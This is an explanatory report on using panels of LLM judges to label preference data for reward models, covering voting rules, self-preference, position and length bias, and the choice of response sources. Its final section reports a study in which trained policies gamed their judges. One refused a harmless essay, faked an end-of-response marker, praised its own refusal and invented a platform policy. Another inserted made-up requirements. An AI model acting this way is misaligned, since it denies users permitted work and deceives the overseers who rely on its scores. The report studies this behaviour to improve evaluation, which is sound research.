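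When judges compare two responses and only unanimous choices are kept, adding neutral judges does not reduce another judge's bias. Suppose two responses are equally good, two judges choose at random, and the third picks the response from its own model family 70% of the time. That response wins 60% of majority labels but 70% of unanimous ones. Among unanimous pairs, the judges' odds multiply, and a neutral judge's odds are 1 to 1, so only a judge that leans the other way can offset the bias. When all three lean the same way, as in the earlier example with rewrites, the result looks like a very clear signal.

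### Measuring self-preference

A judge may choose its own family's responses because they are better, rather than because it favors its family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) separated these explanations using four families of open models. For each of 194 prompts, a judge from each family compared responses from every pair of families, in both orders. No judge evaluated responses it had written itself.

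The Qwen and Yi judges each favoured their own family's responses by 7.6 percentage points, measured against how often the other three judges chose those responses. The Qwen judge chose Qwen responses 62.0% of the time, counting a contradictory verdict as half a win for each side, while the other judges chose them 54.4% of the time. For Yi responses, the figures were 49.7% and 42.1%. By the same measure, the Llama judge favoured its own family by 3.4 points and the Gemma judge by 8.4. Comparing these judges' rates for their own family with their rates for other families makes Qwen look biased (62.0% against 46.0%) and Yi look unbiased (49.7% against 50.1%), because Qwen's responses were the strongest of the four families and Yi's the weakest.

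Other measurements of self-preference differ in size and even in direction. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 judges on pairs of equal quality and found that eight favoured their own responses, nine favoured the other response and three were close to neutral. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UDA*, found self-preference ranging from −38% for GPT-4o to +90% for the small model GLM-4-Flash, relative to other judges' ratings of the same answers. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no family effect after subtracting human scores and the ratings of judges from other families.

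Opposite biases can cancel, as Zhang and colleagues hope when they pull judges towards their consensus. Whether they cancel depends on the rule for combining the judges' choices. Suppose judge 2 in the example is hard on judge 3's family and accepts its bad responses only 5% of the time. The chance that such a response gets a positive label falls from 23% to 15% under the majority rule and from 2.4% to 0.6% under the unanimous rule. It falls only from 74% to 70% under the any-judge rule, because a harsh judge can't block a response that another judge accepts. Zhang and colleagues also warn that if most judges share a bias, their consensus will be a "bias average" rather than a neutral ranking.

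### Hiding names or replacing the judge

Hiding which model wrote each response does little to stop judges from favoring their own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which covers medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked it, and hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias.

Judges may favour same-family responses partly because they find the text easier to predict. Awuni and colleagues found that judges gave each token of a same-family response about twice the probability they gave to a token from another family. Controlling for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. This doesn't prove that predictability causes the preference, since a third factor could make text both more predictable and more appealing. But if it does, removing names can't help much, because the wording remains.

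A developer can instead stop judges from voting on their own family's responses. But if no other judge replaces the excluded one, fewer judges vote on those responses. In the example, two unbiased judges unanimously accept 4% of the family's bad responses, compared with 2.4% when the biased judge was included and 0.8% for other families' bad responses. Under the any-judge rule, only 36% of the family's bad responses become positives, compared with 49% for other families. The developer needs a substitute judge with similar standards, so that every response gets the same number of votes.

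Replacing one judge model with another can't remove a preference that all the judges share. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that judges share a preference for model-written text, with no detectable extra preference for text from their own model. This bias applies when the candidates include human writing.

### Position bias and the cost of swapping

Position bias has declined in some tests. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) changed irrelevant features of response pairs and counted how many more verdicts changed than when they simply repeated the question. By this measure, swapping the order of the responses changed 37 and 21 of 100 verdicts for two judges from 2024, but at most 6 for each of five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

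Position bias is still strong in some other recent models and tasks. On one dataset in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 gave inconsistent verdicts on 55.6% of the pairs when the order of the two outputs was swapped. For summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found a strong preference for the second position in Claude Haiku 4.5, a moderate one in GPT-4o-mini and almost none in DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

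A reversal rate above 50% is a sign that a judge is following position, not just making random errors. If a judge has a steady preference and names the preferred response with probability p each time, its verdicts in the two orders contradict each other with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never above 50%. If it instead follows position, choosing the first response with probability q, the contradiction rate is q² + (1 − q)², which is above 50% unless q is one half. Awuni and colleagues' Gemma judge reversed 78.8% of its verdicts, which corresponds to choosing the first response about 88% of the time. Their Llama and Qwen judges reversed 47.3% and 42.1% of their verdicts, but these rates don't rule out position bias, because a rate below 50% can come from random errors or a mild position bias.

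When several judges see the responses in the same order, position bias becomes a shared error. If three judges each choose the second of two equally good responses 60% of the time, 77% of their unanimous verdicts favor the second response. Randomizing the order turns this bias into noise. But if a developer always shows one model's response second, the reward model learns to prefer that model's style.

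Asking in both orders cancels pure position-following, but it doubles the number of calls and loses every pair on which the judge reverses, including pairs on which it had a real preference. The surviving pairs may also have more of another bias. In Awuni and colleagues' data, the family preference was 21.1 points among pairs with the same winner in both orders, compared with 6.7 points overall. They caution that the surviving pairs come from a different mix of judges, with more from Qwen and fewer from Gemma, so the increase doesn't reflect family preference alone. Still, a developer who keeps only consistent verdicts should check the remaining pairs for family preference. *CARE* (2026) makes the general point that biases in a panel can compound in ways that fixes for a single judge miss.

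### Length bias depends on the judge

Judges no longer all favour longer responses. When Lukassen and colleagues added padding to the better response in each pair, all five 2026 judges chose the worse response more often than they had without it. GPT-3.5 Turbo had favoured padded responses.

But padding is different from useful detail. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) examined 12,249 comparisons of cited answers to scientific questions. After adjustments for content and citations, the open models Gemma 3 and Qwen3 strongly favoured longer answers. Skywork-Critic, a model trained specifically to judge, and the human researchers showed almost no length preference. In an any-judge panel of all three models, Gemma's or Qwen's preference for length would still create positives, because one judge's choice is enough.

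Telling the judges to ignore length barely helped in Hou and colleagues' study, where their verdicts stayed the same at least 97% of the time. Filtering the pairs gives the developer more control. In *LLM-jp-4*, a report on a family of open Japanese models, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) dropped every pair in which one final answer had more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other.

A cap like this limits the length difference within each pair, but not how often the longer response wins. If the longer response wins in 80% of the remaining pairs, the reward model can still learn to favour length. To prevent that, the developer would also need a similar number of pairs in which the shorter response wins. But this could discard a real advantage of longer responses, since some questions need long answers. The LLM-jp-4 project didn't train a version without its filter, so its results don't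 show how much the cap helped.

### What three judges prefer and people don't

Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash judge 27,734 pairs that had human preference labels. They excluded questions with an objectively correct answer. The judges agreed with one another on about 82% of pairs but with people on only about 70%.

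Those figures allow an estimate of what a unanimous filter would keep. When three judges split, exactly two of the three pairings disagree, so the pairwise rates imply a split on about 27% of pairs and unanimity on 73%. If the majority is right on about half of the split pairs, the unanimous labels must match people about 77% of the time. All three judges would then contradict the human label on about 17% of all pairs. If each judge contradicted the human label at the same individual rate but independently of the others, all three would do so on 3%. Some contradictions reflect ordinary disagreement among people, since the prompts asked for opinions, advice or creative writing.

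Wedgwood and colleagues used a small neural network to find differences between paired responses, then measured how each difference affected the choices of three judge models and of people. All three judges favoured responses built on concrete structures and measurable processes over ones that embraced flexibility or uncertainty, while people tended to prefer the opposite. The judges also had a stronger preference than people for responses that discussed emotions and empathy rather than personal growth and resilience. A reward model trained on the judges' unanimous choices would learn both preferences.

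Some preferences appeared in only one or two judges. GPT-5.1 chose responses from OpenAI models 12 percentage points more often than people did. Content may explain part of this gap. In about a quarter of the cases where GPT-5.1 chose the OpenAI response and people did not, only one of the two responses fulfilled an inappropriate request. GPT-5.1 and Claude favoured refusals of such requests more than people did.

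Hou and colleagues found a similar mixture. A typical increase in the variety of sources cited raised a response's chance of winning by 1.8 points with human researchers and by 5.2 to 7.5 points with the four judges, so every rule would exaggerate this preference. A typical increase in the number of citations lowered the chance of winning by 3.5 points with the researchers and by 12.8 with Skywork-Critic, but had no clear effect with Gemma or Qwen. The judges could not open the cited papers, so they may have favoured varied references that were no more reliable.

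Judges can also react to tone in similar ways. All five 2026 judges in Lukassen and colleagues' tests were sensitive to emotional rewrites of otherwise similar answers. Differences between prompts accounted for 90% of the variation in which verdicts changed. Some rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict and others almost none. A model wrote the emotional versions, so some may also have been less clear, and the judges would then have been right to mark them down.

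### Winners and losers from different models

Biases can enter through the choice of responses even when every label is right. If a strong model writes most of the winners and a weak one most of the losers, the reward model can learn to recognise the strong model's style instead of judging quality. It will still score well on held-out pairs from the same two models. But style won't help it rank several responses from a single policy, because they all have nearly the same style.

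Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in safety training in *More is Less*. They took 10,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, built preference pairs in several ways, and used DPO to train six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each set of pairs. They gave each trained model harmful requests and counted how often GPT-4o rated the answer as fully harmful. The averages and ranges below cover the six models.

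| Source of the pairs | Average attack success | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Human-chosen response over the model's own | 57% | 31–69% |
| Larger model's response over the model's own | 55% | 33–69% |
| GPT-4o's response over the model's own | 54% | 30–66% |
| Best and worst from six similar-sized models | 28% | 3–45% |
| Original human-labelled pairs | 26% | 4–41% |
| Best and worst from eleven models | 22% | 4–39% |
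| Best and worst of the model's own responses | 14% | 1–29% |

When GPT-4o wrote the winning responses, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, but the models stayed easy to attack. A simple linear classifier could separate these winners from the losers almost perfectly. When the model being trained wrote both responses, the classifier's scores for winners and losers overlapped, and the loss fell slowly. The safest models came from data in which winners and losers were moderately easy to separate, since pairs that are too hard to tell apart may contain little information about safety.

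The gap between 54% and 14% overstates the effect of the source. In the top three rows, the label depended only on who wrote the response, whereas a reward model chose the winners in the "best and worst" rows. Among the "best and worst" rows, drawing responses from several models raised the average from 14% to 22% or 28%. The ranking also depends on how harm is measured. A cruder keyword count reversed part of it, giving 36% for the eleven-model pool and 54% for the model's own responses. GPT-4o's ratings are more informative because it read the whole answer, but the disagreement is a reason for caution.

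The choice of sources made almost no difference on general tests such as multiple-choice knowledge and common-sense questions, consistent with the earlier finding that pairs from a strong and a weak model can improve general performance. For one model, whose attack success was 51%, Wang and colleagues also tried to repair the pairs whose winners humans had chosen. Matching the average lengths changed attack success to 49%, cleaning up the formatting changed it to 60%, and matching relevance changed it to 53%. Removing one visible feature at a time therefore didn't remove the difference between the sources.

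Drawing both responses from one model is therefore the better-supported remedy, and the LLM-jp-4 project did this with four responses per prompt. It also stops a judge's preference for its own model family from deciding the winner. In the three-judge example, judge 3 would still be lenient, but equally so towards both responses.

A developer who needs responses from several models can run the classifier test before training. The classifier predicts the winner of each held-out pair from the text of the responses alone, then predicts which model wrote each response. If the two predictions nearly always match, the pairs mostly teach the reward model to recognize which model wrote a response. The developer can then add pairs in which the strong model's response loses, or pair only responses from the same model.

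### The missing close pairs

The unanimous rule tends to drop comparisons between responses of similar quality, as the Donkey experiment showed. Filters on scores do the same. The LLM-jp-4 project, for example, kept a pair for helpfulness training only if its two scores differed by at least two points on a ten-point scale.

Test pairs with large differences in quality can hide a bias in the reward model. Suppose the model adds 0.5 points to whichever response is longer but otherwise measures quality perfectly. If every test pair differs in quality by at least two points, the model ranks all of them correctly, so it appears to have no length bias. Training then makes the policy's responses better and closer to each other in quality. Once they differ by less than 0.5 points, the longer response always gets the higher score, and the policy learns to write longer answers.

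Removing disputed pairs from both the training set and the test set hides this fault. A developer can train on undisputed pairs but should test on close pairs that humans have labeled, chosen so that the longer response wins about half the time. Keeping disputed pairs with soft labels also gives the reward model some information about small differences, though the quality of that information depends on why the judges disagreed.

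### Policies trained against a judge

Good agreement on a fixed test set doesn't guarantee a good reward signal. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as a gold-standard judge. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9, then trained policies to earn high scores from the smaller judges. Some of these judges reasoned before scoring. Others scored without written reasoning, which makes them closer to an ordinary reward model.

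The table compares each judge's agreement with the gold standard (Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect) with the outcome of policy training.

| Smaller judge | Agreement | Did policies keep high gold-standard scores? |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | No |
| 14B, no reasoning, given marking rubrics | 89.7 | No |
| 8B, reasoning, trained without the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | No |
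| 4B, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Yes |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Yes |

Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from them, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it, and the usual safeguard, a penalty for drifting from the starting policy, didn't prevent it either. The agreement figures didn't predict the fall, since the 14B judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table.

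The policies that kept high gold-standard scores had learned to deceive the judge. When asked for a short essay on habits for success, a trained Llama 3.1 8B model refused, inserted a marker to suggest its response had ended, praised the refusal, and invented a platform policy that banned essays. It used this strategy consistently in more than 100 examples the researchers inspected. Rewriting the gold-standard judge's instructions to target the strategy did not stop it.

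The trick also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the same policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, above Gemini 2.5's 85.2%. A second Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared responses in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3. Its responses included invented requirements, which GPT-4.1 tended to treat as part of the user's request.

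A panel of the Qwen judge, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 might therefore have approved these responses unanimously. The panel wouldn't have been very diverse, because the Qwen judge had learned from gpt-oss-120b and OpenAI made the other two. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether judges from unrelated developers would have caught the trick.

The smaller judges had also learned only from the responses of models other than the policies they would later score. Any reward model trained on a fixed set of pairs has this weakness, whichever voting rule produced the labels. A developer can reduce it by collecting new pairs from the policy during training and having people read some of the policy's highest-scoring responses, since one reader is enough to catch an error such as a refusal to write a harmless essay.
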